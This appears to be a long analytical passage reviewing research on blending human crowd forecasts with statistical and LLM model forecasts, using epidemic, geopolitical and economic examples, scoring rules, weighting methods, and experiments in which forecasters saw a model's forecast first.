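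The possible gain in Brier score is also small. If markets priced a set of conflicts at 10% and 6% of them happened, lowering every price by four points would improve the score by 0.0016. To improve it more, a model would have to help identify which conflicts are more likely to break out. It could do so even if the markets were well calibrated, because a forecaster who gives every country the same correct base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which countries are more likely to go to war.

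These studies give reasons to expect some benefit from combining human forecasts with base rates, but they don't show that a blend would beat both sources on wars or coups. Most of the direct evidence for blending comes from sales forecasting, where surprises are smaller and results come in every month.

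## Epidemic forecasts: a gain for cases, none for deaths

An epidemic produces new figures every week, whereas coups and wars are too rare to give forecasters much feedback. During the covid-19 pandemic, the same people and models often forecast both cases and deaths, so researchers could check whether combining human and model forecasts helped equally with both. In the United States in early 2021, adding human forecasts to model forecasts improved accuracy for cases but didn't reliably improve it for deaths. Researchers found much the same in Germany and Poland, but not in the UK.

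Most of the model forecasts came from forecast hubs, projects that collect forecasts from many research groups in a standard format and combine them into a single forecast, called an ensemble. Some of the models predict a series from its own past values, as ARIMA does. Others simulate how an infection spreads through a population.

### Scoring a range of numbers

Epidemic forecasters usually give a median, which they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below, and several intervals, such as one they give a 50% chance of containing the result. The weighted interval score (WIS) penalizes a median that is far from the result, wide intervals, and results that fall outside an interval. Lower scores are better, and they are in the same units as the forecast. For a forecast with only a median, the score equals the absolute error.

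For a median and a single 50% interval, the score is (2·*m* + *w* + 4·*x*)/6, where *m* is the distance from the median to the result, *w* is the width of the interval and *x* is how far the result lies outside it. Suppose someone forecasts 100,000 cases, with an interval from 90,000 to 120,000. If there are 110,000 cases, the score is (20,000 + 30,000)/6, or about 8,300. If there are 130,000, the score is about 21,700. With 130,000 cases, a more confident forecaster with the same median but an interval from 95,000 to 105,000 would score about 28,300.

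Any disagreement between sources makes a blend better than the average of its sources' scores under the Brier score, but under the WIS it helps only where the sources fall on opposite sides of the result. Suppose two forecasters have medians of 100,000 and 140,000, which average 120,000. If the result is 110,000, their errors are 10,000 and 30,000, a mean of 20,000, while the blend is off by only 10,000. If the result is 150,000, their errors are 50,000 and 10,000, and the blend is off by 30,000, the same as their mean error.

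### Six surveys in the United States

In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) ran six monthly surveys from January to June 2021. In each, they asked people to forecast the number of new covid-19 cases and deaths in the US during a particular week, two or three weeks ahead, which made 12 forecasts in all. 68 people took part on Metaculus and, from February, 323 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub supplied forecasts from 46 models. For a fair comparison, McAndrew and colleagues ignored human forecasts made after the models' deadline.

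On average, individual people were slightly less accurate than individual models. Merging the forecasts within each group removed most of that difference, and the human ensemble was about as accurate as the model ensemble for both cases and deaths.

On cases, the most successful hybrid had an average WIS 8,624 lower than the models alone. It used the best-scoring of ten ways to handle missing forecasts, so this figure probably overstates the benefit. A simpler hybrid, which gave everyone equal weight and left out anyone who had missed a question so far, beat the models by only about 2,800. McAndrew and colleagues say this simpler hybrid performed similarly to the models, but later cite it as some of their best evidence for adding human judgement.

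Both gains are hard to interpret because new US cases fell from around a million a week in late January to fewer than 100,000 by late June. An average gain of 8,624 over six surveys adds up to about 52,000, or roughly 5% of one week's cases in late January, so one better forecast that month could account for all of it.

With only six surveys, chance could also have a large effect on the results. If two methods are equally good, one or the other will still do better in all six comparisons about 3% of the time. Cases and deaths were also falling for most of the period, so the results may not hold when an epidemic is growing or about to peak. McAndrew and colleagues describe the work as hypothesis-generating.

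One version of the hybrid weighted forecasters by past accuracy. Its case forecasts did about as well as the models or better in all six surveys, and beat the people alone in five. This is the closest the study comes to showing that a hybrid beat both sources.

The hybrid may have improved on the models' case forecasts mainly by moving towards the human forecast, whose median was closer more often. The gain probably didn't come from opposite errors cancelling out, because in each of the six surveys the human and model ensembles' medians for cases were either both too high or both too low. An average of the two medians could therefore never have been closer than the better one.

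On deaths, most versions of the hybrid did about as well as the models or worse. A hybrid that weighted forecasters by past accuracy beat the models in two surveys, but the models still did better overall.

### Most people skip most questions

By the models' deadline, the average person had made no forecast for 71% of the questions, compared with 34% for the average model. Many people waited until a survey was about to close, but counting their late forecasts only lowered the figure to 66%. These gaps make it hard to weight people by their past accuracy, because they have answered different questions. Leaving out everyone who missed a question would remove most of the crowd.

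McAndrew and colleagues tried two ways of filling in missing forecasts. The first, "spotty memory", includes everyone who forecast both cases and deaths in the current survey and fills in only the forecasts they missed in the past, so the filled-in forecasts affect people's weights but not their current forecasts. The second, "defer to the crowd", includes anyone who has ever answered and also fills in their current forecast if it is missing. Both methods fill in a missing forecast using other people's forecasts of the same quantity, for example by taking the median.

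Giving the crowd's median to people who didn't answer changes the merged forecast even if everyone has equal weight. Suppose three out of ten people answer, with forecasts of 100,000, 110,000 and 150,000 cases. Their average is 120,000. Giving the other seven people the median of 110,000 lowers the average to 113,000. This reduces the influence of the highest forecast, which is often sensible, but the seven absent people add no information. If a hybrid gains accuracy this way, some of the gain may come from better handling of outliers.

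The hybrid with the largest gain on cases used spotty memory and filled in each missing forecast with the crowd's median. That median is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast, so this method can give people a better record for the surveys they skipped than for the ones they answered. With only six surveys, it is hard to tell whether this helped or hurt the hybrid.

### Why deaths might be different

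McAndrew and colleagues suggest that models have an advantage on deaths because reported cases are an early signal of them. If 1% of reported cases lead to a death about three weeks later, 100,000 cases this week will be followed by about 1,000 deaths. A model can estimate the ratio and the delay from data, while people who guess at them add noise. Cases have no equally good early signal, so knowing about a new lockdown or a change in testing is more useful for forecasting them. McAndrew and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because they don't know whether their forecasters looked at case figures when they forecast deaths.

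Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence for it in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*. They ran one model that forecast deaths only from past deaths and another that forecast them from reported cases. Two weeks ahead, the first model's WIS was 1.79 times that of an ensemble of other groups' models, and the second's was 1.22 times, so using the case figures cut the error by almost a third. The human crowd's WIS was 1.26 times the ensemble's, although forecasters could see the case figures in the app they used. They probably found it harder to convert cases into deaths than to find the data.

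### Insurance in Germany and Poland

Bosse and colleagues collected human forecasts for 21 weeks from October 2020. Only 32 people took part, with a median of six contributing to each forecast, and most dropped out after their first submission. The only two who forecast every week were co-authors.

The crowd still did well on cases. When German cases stopped rising in November, every forecast overshot, but the crowd adapted fastest. Its members may have known about the partial lockdown Germany had announced on 2 November and about stricter rules on who could get a test.

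This study also tested a combination, unlike many studies of epidemic forecasts. The forecast hub had combined the crowd's forecast, the model based only on past cases or past deaths, and about five other models by taking the median at each point of the forecast. The table compares two-week-ahead forecasts from this hybrid and its sources. Scores are relative to the other models' ensemble, so a score below 1 is better.

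| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Other models' ensemble | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd alone | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Hybrid | 0.90 | 1.01 |

The hybrid came within about 1% of the better source on both targets but beat it on neither. It would have been a good hedge for a health ministry that didn't know which source to trust. It did worse than the crowd at forecasting cases three or four weeks ahead.

The death forecasts also show that a source's accuracy doesn't determine how much it improves an ensemble. The model that used reported cases was about as inaccurate as the crowd, yet adding it improved the ensemble's death forecasts at every horizon, while adding the crowd mostly made them worse. But the model's benefit depended on combining forecasts by their median. When Bosse and colleagues used the mean instead, the model's effect was mixed and mostly slightly negative.

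The crowd was also badly overconfident about cases. Two weeks ahead, its 50% intervals contained the result 36% of the time and its 90% intervals only 55% of the time. Widening the intervals would probably have improved its score without any new information. Blending in a less confident model can widen them somewhat, so part of a hybrid's gain may come from correcting overconfidence.

### The pattern breaks down in the UK

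Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, repeated the exercise for 13 weeks from May to August 2021. They ran it as a public tournament with small prizes. In total, 90 people took part, with a median of 17 a week. Some participants forecast cases and deaths directly. Others forecast the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, and a model converted their forecasts into forecasts of cases and deaths. Some did both.

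The table gives scores for two-week-ahead forecasts, relative to the European hub's ensemble. An error of 10,000 cases counts the same on the ordinary scale whether there are 20,000 cases or 300,000, while on the log scale an error of 10% counts about the same at any level.

| | Cases, ordinary | Cases, log | Deaths, ordinary | Deaths, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct crowd forecast | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
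| Reproduction-number forecast | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both merged | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

On the ordinary scale, the direct crowd forecast was slightly worse than the ensemble on cases and better on deaths, the opposite of the result in Germany and Poland. The ratio of deaths to cases was changing quickly at the time. Vaccination was reducing the risk of death, the Delta variant was spreading, and the European football championship probably shifted infections towards younger people. Models that relied on the old ratio would have lost some of their advantage. Deaths also rose slowly and steadily, which may have made them easy for people to forecast.

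The reproduction-number forecasts of deaths show what can go wrong when a model converts a human forecast. The model assumed that the ratio of deaths to cases would stay at its recent level. Participants could preview the cases their forecasts implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't change the ratio. McAndrew and colleagues had recommended a similar approach, in which people forecast cases and a model uses those forecasts to predict deaths. The UK results don't rule out this approach, but they suggest that people should be able to see and correct the model's output.

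A combination of the direct and reproduction-number forecasts beat both on the log scale but not on the ordinary scale, where the few weeks around the July peak in cases dominated the average. McAndrew and colleagues also used the ordinary scale for their US surveys, so a log scale might have produced a different result there too.

The comparison with the hub is weaker evidence than in the earlier study because the hub's ensemble included the merged crowd forecast, alongside about nine others. This overlap makes the crowd forecast and the ensemble look more alike than they were. There were also only 13 weeks of forecasts, and most differences were small compared with the variation from week to week.

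### Flu and an unfamiliar disease

Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017), in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, compared people with statistical systems but didn't combine them. On their website, Epicast, volunteers saw the flu season so far and drew how they thought it would continue, for the US as a whole and each of ten regions. Epicast had 48 volunteers in 2014–15 and 23 in 2015–16. Farrow and colleagues took the median of the volunteers' predictions.

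Across all targets, Epicast came closer to the actual result than each of four statistical systems more than half the time. It did best on forecasts one to four weeks ahead. When Farrow and colleagues scored the probabilities each system gave to the timing and height of the season's peak, the statistical systems nearly always did better than Epicast. Epicast based its uncertainty on how much the volunteers disagreed, which can produce false confidence if they all make the same guess.

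People, like models, seem to need past outbreaks to learn from, so they may not have a larger advantage with an unfamiliar disease. Farrow and colleagues had 12 experts forecast chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that had recently reached the Americas, across 55 countries and territories. One week ahead, fewer than a third of the predictions were within 10% of the true count. Ten weeks ahead, more than half were off by over 50%. Epicast reportedly ranked in the top quarter of entries to a US government contest but wasn't among the six winners. Del Valle, McMahon and colleagues (2018), in *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge*, report that simpler models appeared to do better than complex ones.

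More recently, *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues, 2025) also compared human and model forecasts without combining them. In November 2024, 114 public health officials had five minutes to answer each of two questions about the coming flu season in Pennsylvania. For the share of cases caused by H3 flu, the officials gave the correct range a 25% chance, compared with 6% from a simple model. For peak hospital admissions, the officials gave the correct range a 5% chance, compared with 7% from the model. The model also gave a 21% chance to a peak below 200, but the actual peak was 4,318.

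An equal-weight blend would have assigned probabilities of 15.5% and 6% to the two correct answers. Multiplying each source's two probabilities gives 1.25% for the officials, 0.93% for the blend and 0.42% for the model, so the blend would have beaten the model but not the officials. Two questions are far too few to generalize from.

### Putting human forecasts inside a flu model

A larger flu study, *Chimeric Forecasting* (McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues, 2024), did test a hybrid. The researchers collected 696 forecasts from Metaculus users during the 2023–24 season, predicting when flu hospital admissions would peak in ten populous states and how high the peak would be. They fitted an epidemic model to both the hospital data and these predictions, giving the two equal weight, and used a second model to extend the human forecasts to the other 40 states.

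The table compares the hybrid and the human forecasts with the same epidemic model fitted only to hospital data. A negative score means the forecast did better than that model.

| | Peak height, hybrid | Peak height, people | Peak week, hybrid | Peak week, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before the peak | −0.86 | −0.94 | −0.66 | −0.54 |
| At the peak | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.59 | −0.77 |
| Four weeks after | −0.47 | 4.26 | −0.25 | −0.91 |

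The hybrid never clearly beat both the people and the model at once. Four weeks before the peak, when a warning is most useful, the hybrid and the people were both much better than the model, with no statistically significant difference between them. At the peak and afterwards, the people were better at judging when it had occurred. After the peak, the hybrid avoided the people's very bad forecasts of the peak's height, but by then it wasn't significantly better than the model.

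The hybrid could also forecast admissions for every week, which the Metaculus users hadn't done. It beat the model alone on forecasts more than four weeks ahead but did worse on shorter ones near the peak. Without human forecasts, the model tended to set the number of people who could still catch flu very high, so it predicted explosive growth. The human forecasts lowered that number, which prevented large overshoots later in the season but made the hybrid's forecasts too low while admissions were surging. A limit based on the peaks of past seasons might have prevented some of the overshooting without a crowd.

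### Another model or a crowd?

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, examined how much an ensemble gains from having more models and more varied ones. They used a year of case and death forecasts for five countries from the European hub, starting in March 2021. They built every possible ensemble from the models that had submitted often enough, and compared these with an ensemble of all the available models. Accuracy improved most between two and four models, then levelled off or improved more slowly. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, similarly found that US flu and covid-19 ensembles need more than three models to be reliably accurate, with diminishing returns after that.

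Variety among the models had no clear effect on an ensemble's accuracy. Becker and colleagues sorted the models into three types, based on how much they simulated the spread of infection or relied on statistical patterns. Ensembles that mixed types did no better overall than single-type ensembles, although there were few single-type ensembles to compare. The distance between the models' forecasts didn't predict an ensemble's accuracy either.

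Becker and colleagues contrast this with Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, under which disagreement reduces a blend's error. But a model that disagrees strongly with the others may be wrong, and the identity doesn't hold for the WIS. Models that all follow the latest trend also tend to err in the same direction at a turning point, whatever their type.

These results don't show whether a crowd adds more than another model would, because Becker and colleagues compared only types of model. The crowd may have added more in Germany and Poland, where the hub already had about five other models, enough for the gains from another one to be small. Adding the crowd still improved case forecasts at every horizon, so it probably had some information about cases that the models lacked. A hub with only one or two models might do better to look for another model before recruiting a crowd, especially if most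 volunteers will leave after a week.

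## How much weight to give the model

SAGE had to forecast from the first day of the 2019 HFC trial, before any of its questions had closed, so its team set the model's weight with a simple rule. Methods that estimate weights from past results often do no better than a plain average unless they have a lot of results.

### SAGE's method, step by step

SAGE first merged the human forecasts, keeping the most recent 40% on each question and discounting the older ones among them. Benjamin and colleagues report that it gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often and in small steps, or wrote longer explanations with more sources and numbers. Updating habits and explanations are useful early in a season because they are visible before any question closes.

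SAGE then recalibrated the forecasts. It made individual forecasts less extreme, because individuals tend to be overconfident, and the merged forecast more extreme, because averages tend to be underconfident. The winning version instead made merged forecasts less extreme at the start of the season and only slightly more extreme by the end. It also weighted people more unequally as the season went on.

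SAGE then added the model's forecast, giving it the weight of eight people of average skill on time-series questions and four on other questions, where the models were cruder.

For example, suppose ten people have answered a yes/no question about a price. SAGE keeps the latest four forecasts, which are 80% from today, 60% and 70% from a week ago, and 90% from two weeks ago. If forecasts lose half their weight each week (an invented rate), the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. Suppose the person who said 60% has an excellent record and gets double weight. The weighted average is then 72%, and extremizing with an exponent of 1.2 raises it to 75%. The four people have a total weight of 2.75 and the model has 8, so the model gets 74% of the weight. If the model's forecast is 30%, the final forecast is 42%.

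### The model's share shrinks as the crowd grows

A time-series model gets the same weight as eight people. If *n* people are weighted equally, its share of the total is 8/(*n* + 8), which is 67% with four people and 17% with 40. On other questions, the model gets the same weight as four people, so its share is 50% with four people and 9% with 40.

SAGE's team first set the model's weight as a fixed fraction of the whole crowd's weight. If that fraction was a quarter, the model got 20% of the total whether four people had answered or 400. The later rule gives the model more weight when the crowd is small, out of date or unskilled, which is when the crowd is least accurate.

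Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, fitted weights to past results and found that LLM forecasts received an average weight of 20% on the markets and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 3% on those with the most.

If everyone's errors are independent, it is exactly right to count the model as a fixed number of people. A model with an eighth of one person's average squared error should then count as eight people. But adding people doesn't remove the errors they share, so the model's weight shouldn't keep falling towards zero as the crowd grows. In the earlier petrol example, each person was typically off by 5 shillings and any two people's errors had a correlation of 0.2. If a model had an eighth of one person's squared error, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, its best weight would be 76% with four people and still 64% with 40.

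SAGE may therefore have given its models too little weight on popular questions. The winning method used both SAGE's and the control group's forecasts, so the latest 40% amounted to about 150 forecasts on an average question. A time-series model would have had about 5% of the weight, or somewhat more once older forecasts were discounted. Yet SAGE's best model was nearly as accurate as the best aggregate of people who hadn't seen model forecasts, and equally accurate sources should get equal weights. The small weight may be one reason adding the models at the last stage improved the score by only about 0.001.

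There were also good reasons to give the model a low weight. The full crowd was probably more accurate than that aggregate, which came from only 190 people. Many people had already seen a model's forecast, so the crowd's forecast partly included it. A low weight also limited the damage when bad data produced an absurd model forecast.

### Why a crowd's average can be too cautious

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses a coin to explain the case for extremizing. The coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two people each see one flip, which lands heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is 2/3. If they saw different flips, there have been two heads, and the right forecast is 3/4. The average is 2/3 in both cases, so it is too cautious when people have different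 information.

The right exponent for extremizing is 1 (no change) if the forecasters saw the same coin flip, and about 1.6 if they saw different ones. In an example from *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), the best combined forecast rises from 2/3 to 4/5 as the forecasters share less information, an increase that corresponds to an exponent of 2.

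*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) shows that even an optimally weighted average is underconfident, especially when forecasters use very different information. The average needs less correction when the forecasters work closely together. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that extremizing generally improves crowd averages, but that the average of a team of superforecasters often needs little or none.

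People forecasting on SAGE could follow the news, but they could also see the past prices that were the model's only input, and often the model's forecast as well. If the crowd and the model both give an event a 70% chance because of the same price trend, their agreement is no reason for more confidence. Extremizing with an exponent of 2 would move the forecast to 84% and worsen the expected Brier score by 0.021 on the 0-to-1 scale. If their evidence were entirely separate and the event had started at even odds, 84% would be correct, and staying at 70% would worsen the expected score by the same amount. SAGE extremized the human forecast before adding the model, so it didn't treat agreement between the two as extra evidence.

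Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction when an event is rare. Suppose coups have a base rate of 1%, and a crowd and a model each arrive at 10% from separate evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 11, so together they imply a probability of about 55%. Extremizing with an exponent of 2 would instead lower the forecast to 1.2%, because the formula moves probabilities away from 50%, not from the base rate.

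With enough past results, forecasters can measure how much correction a blend needs. Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated their blends by comparing earlier blended forecasts with what happened. They made no corrections until at least 150 earlier forecasts had outcomes. Recalibration improved the Brier score from 0.0741 to 0.0732 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Weights fitted to past accuracy often fail to beat equal weights, even though they should. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), they found that the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data. The pattern persisted in the later M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series. *Forecast combinations* reports that an equal-weight average came third on the yearly series, and the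 median of four simple models came sixth in the main contest.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes findings that estimation error can leave fitted weights further from the true best weights than equal weights are. Forecast sources also change, since a model that did well in a stable period may do badly after a shock, and people join and leave a crowd.

In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) show that fitted weights can fail badly. They combined entries to the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales. They had 21 days of past forecasts for fitting weights and tested the combined forecasts on the next seven days, using 154 sales series. The table gives the average error, scaled so that series are comparable. Lower is better.

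| Method | 5 teams | 15 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.368 |
| Best recent team only | 0.381 | 0.397 | 0.387 |
| Regression, weights unrestricted | 0.430 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| Weights based on each team's past error | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.361 |
| The same, adjusted for shared errors | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.352 |
| Su and colleagues' method | 0.340 | 0.335 | 0.345 |

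With 15 teams, the regression had to estimate 15 weights from 21 days of results, and its error was more than twice that of the plain average. Picking the team with the best recent record also did worse than averaging. The more restrained methods mostly did slightly better than the plain average, especially with 50 teams, when there were more weak teams to give less weight.

Su and colleagues' own method starts from weights based on past accuracy, then gives less weight to any current forecast that is far from the others. It beat the plain average by 2% to 6% in the M5 data. In a US survey of professional economists, it reduced the error by 4% for GDP growth, 6% for changes in unemployment and 3% for inflation. There, weights based only on past accuracy did worse than the plain average for GDP growth and inflation.

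Their method probably helps less when combining just one crowd forecast with one model forecast. Two forecasts are always equally far from their average, so neither is an outlier. The method therefore only moves the historical weights towards equal weights, which may still be sensible if the track record is short.

Some of the puzzle may come from weak tests. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) simulates a case in which the best weights are 25% and 75%. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected their advantage over equal weights less than half the time. A study that finds no significant gain from fitted weights therefore doesn't show that equal weights are best. Frazier and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the models and their weights together, but a crowd's forecasts can't be refitted this way.

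### When fitted weights are worth the trouble

When blending two sources, fitted weights should beat equal ones if the true accuracy gap between the sources is larger than the standard error of its estimate. By the earlier identity, equal weights add *G*²/(4*D*) to the error of the best weights, where *G* is the gap and *D* the disagreement. Fitted weights add *SE*²/(4*D*) on average, where *SE* is the standard error of the estimated gap.

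In the earlier example, the crowd scored 0.16, the model scored 0.20 and *D* was 0.08. About 30 resolved questions would be enough for fitted weights to break even with equal ones. If the gap between the two scores were 0.02 instead of 0.04, it would take about 120 questions, and if it were 0.01, about 460. Fitting weights is therefore most worthwhile when one source is clearly better, and equal weights are sensible when the two are close. These figures assume that each source's accuracy stays the same over time. Weighting many people or models separately takes far more data.

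One way to get more data is to learn from many series at once. *Forecast combinations* describes a method that came second in the M4 competition by learning to weight nine standard models using 42 features of each series, such as its trend and seasonality. A series with a short history could benefit from what the method learned from thousands of others.

Tiwari and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea. They had 4,974 resolved questions from nine sources, including prediction markets, crowds and economic data. They fitted one set of weights to all the questions and a separate set for each source, then took a weighted average of the two. With *n* past questions from a source, its own weights counted for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the average, which is a sixth with ten questions and half with 50. The system didn't use fitted weights until it had 150 resolved questions.

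Using separate weights for each source improved the Brier score by 0.0011 compared with a single set. Allowing negative weights also helped slightly. Four more flexible methods did better by less than 0.0002, which wasn't statistically significant. Even with thousands of questions, most of the benefit came from a fairly simple method. A test on 1,173 later questions also favoured the fitted blend over the sources' own recalibrated forecasts, but the result was inconclusive.

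### A neural network that learns whom to trust

Anchor attention, the method Huang and colleagues developed with SAGE data, learns far more detailed weights. It represents each forecaster, human or machine, as a list of numbers, and similarly represents the question's text. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the Brier score. To weight a forecast, the method compares the question and the current date with a summary of who made the forecast, what the forecast was, and features such as how much people disagree. The same person can therefore get a high weight on oil prices and a low one on elections.

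Huang and colleagues used 98,258 forecasts by 2,240 people on 375 questions, and forecasts from three time-series models. Anchor attention had a mean Brier score of 0.251 on the 0-to-2 scale. The best baseline, which merged forecasts much as the better ACE algorithms did, scored 0.304. An unweighted average that only discounted old forecasts scored 0.321. Anchor attention's improvement over the best baseline was therefore about three times that baseline's improvement over the simple average.

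Very little of this gain seems to come from combining human and model forecasts. In the comparison of inputs described earlier, adding model forecasts to human forecasts improved the score by only 0.007, and only when labels showed which forecaster made each forecast.

The test was also easier than live forecasting. Huang and colleagues divided the questions into five groups and tested the method on each group after training it on the other four. The method could therefore learn which forecasters were reliable from questions that closed after the one it was forecasting. Some questions also asked about the same price on different dates, so the training set could contain questions closely related to a test question. The baselines learned from the same training questions, but a method with many more parameters can gain more from this extra information.

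In the live 2019 trial, SAGE's team tried several complex methods, including some that used many models at once or analysed the wording of questions and explanations. Benjamin and colleagues report that most did worse than the simpler methods, with anchor attention as an exception. They attribute this to a lack of resolved questions early in the season and to new data sources, which forced them to retrain the methods partway through. The best method that ran in real time was still the one that counted a model as eight or four people.

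### Asking an LLM to weight economists

An LLM can combine forecasts without fitted weights. In *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (Ren and Wang, 2025), the LLM Qwen received three quarters of past forecasts and outcomes from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and had to produce a combined forecast. This is a hard test because *Forecast combinations* reports that few methods had beaten the survey's plain average for growth and unemployment.

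For forecasts one year ahead, Qwen's typical percentage error was about 11% lower than the plain average's. The improvement was about 23% for GDP growth and 6% for unemployment, with no significant difference for inflation. Two years ahead, there was no significant improvement overall. Another LLM, DeepSeek, reduced the one-year error by about 8%, but this reduction was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

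It isn't clear that better weighting produced these gains. The prompt also told the LLM to correct for experts' slow reactions and account for recent trends, so the LLM could produce a forecast that no average would give. When Ren and Wang removed any one of the three instructions, including the one about weighting experts by past accuracy, the improvement shrank to 3% or 4% and was no longer significant.

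A more serious problem is that Qwen's training data probably included many of the outcomes, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The survey began in 1999 and the prompt gave the date of each forecast, so Qwen could have improved on the economists' average by using information about what happened, even if it could not identify the more reliable economists. A fair test would use only surveys whose outcomes became known after the LLM's training ended.

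## What happens when forecasters see the model first

SAGE's aggregation algorithm set the model's weight, but when people see a model's forecast before making their own, each person decides how much to rely on it. The forecast can correct an individual's mistakes, but it also makes people's errors more like the model's and one another's, so averaging cancels less of the error.

The earlier example of thin crowds illustrates the trade-off. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, one person and the model each scored 0.200, and the average forecast of forty people scored 0.161. Suppose everyone now sees the model's forecast and moves part of the way towards it.

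| Weight each person gives the model | One person's score | Score of forty people's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.200 | 0.161 |
| 14% | 0.189 | 0.160 |
| 25% | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| 50% | 0.178 | 0.168 |

Forecasters who want the best individual score should move halfway to the model's forecast. If all forty do this, each person's score improves by 0.022, but the score of their average forecast gets worse by 0.007. The correlation between any two people's errors rises from about 0.80 to 0.94. The best weight on the model for the crowd's average is only about 12%, because averaging has already removed most of the random error.

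If everyone gives the model the same weight, their average forecast equals a blend of the original crowd forecast and the model at that weight. Showing people the model is therefore harmless if that weight suits the crowd. It can beat a fixed blend if people rely on the model more when it is likely to be right. But an organiser who doesn't know how much weight people gave the model can easily count it twice. If people give the model 25% of the weight and the organiser then blends their average forecast with the model at 25%, the model's total weight is 44%.

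### SAGE's three groups

In the 2019 trial, SAGE randomly assigned its users to three groups. The first saw news articles and charts of past data. The second also saw an ARIMA forecast on the chart. The third could switch models, change the range of data a model used, or enter a mean and variance that the system turned into probabilities. Fewer than half of the questions had charts or model forecasts.

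The table shows individual scores on all 398 questions, as Benjamin and colleagues report them. The scores are in standard deviations, adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Median score | Score that the best quarter beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, on a separate platform | 538 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 190 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model | 158 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
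| Charts and adjustable model | 199 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that seeing the model helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The biggest improvement was on questions with charts, where skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group. This difference is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and could partly reflect the different platforms.

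The evidence about skill is also weaker than it looks, because Benjamin and colleagues seem to have identified skilled forecasters by the same scores they were comparing. Scores varied more among forecasters who saw the basic model than among those who saw only charts, but the averages were almost the same. So seeing the model may have helped some people and hurt others, regardless of their prior skill.

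The crowd could still gain because SAGE's aggregation gave skilled forecasters more weight. Merged forecasts were 6% better when people could see a model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The adjustable tools made little difference, and people very rarely used them. The third group had the best average score of the three across all questions but did not do well on those with charts. Its lead must have come from questions where it had no extra tools, so the groups probably differed somewhat by chance.

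SAGE also tested a training course of about 30 minutes. It used a cartoon story to teach probabilistic reasoning, how the models worked, and how to avoid trusting them too much or too little. Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned people to take the course or to read popular articles about forecasting. Trained forecasters did better afterwards, with Cohen's *d* of 0.56, which would put the average trained forecaster ahead of about 71% of untrained ones. People who saw an animated version were more accurate than those who saw a static one and attempted about 5% more questions.

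This is a large effect for half an hour's work. But the course taught general forecasting skills as well as the use of models, so the effect doesn't show that people learned when to trust the model. A human-only platform could get some of the same benefit.

### Who moved towards the model

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) measured how far SAGE's users followed the model. It used forecasts made by unpaid volunteers in 2018, when SAGE randomly assigned people to see a chart either alone or with an ARIMA forecast. Nobody had recorded what the people shown the ARIMA forecast thought before seeing it, so Abeliuk and colleagues used the chart-only group's forecasts as a substitute. They then estimated the weight on the model that would best turn the chart-only group's forecasts into the other group's.

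Forecasters gave the model an average weight of only 14%. Someone who initially gave an event a 60% chance would typically have moved to about 63% after seeing a model forecast of 80%. In the example above, 14% is close to the best weight for a crowd of forty, but a single forecaster using that weight would have missed about half of the model's potential benefit.

People's forecasts also became more alike. Their variance fell 29%, from 0.073 to 0.052, about what one would expect if everyone moved 14% to 16% of the way towards the same number. A smaller spread can reflect less random error, but it becomes a problem when people gather around a bad forecast.

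Abeliuk and colleagues measured forecasters' skill on 126 separate questions that had no model forecasts, which avoids the problem with the 2019 comparison. When the model didn't support what people already thought, skilled forecasters gave it about 15% of the weight and less skilled ones about 7%. Both groups gave it about six percentage points more when it did. Skilled forecasters were also better at recognising when the model would help. When the model's accuracy relative to people rose by one standard deviation, they increased its weight by 4.6 points. Less skilled forecasters increased it by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

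It is less clear that any of this made the forecasts more accurate, because Abeliuk and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison of the two groups' overall accuracy. They simulated how the first group's forecasts would have changed with different levels of trust in the model. More trust would have improved accuracy when the model was better than most people, but reduced it by more when the model was worse. Forecasters would have been more accurate if they had been better at telling these cases apart. Favouring models that confirmed existing views had little effect on accuracy, and most of the harm came from poor models.

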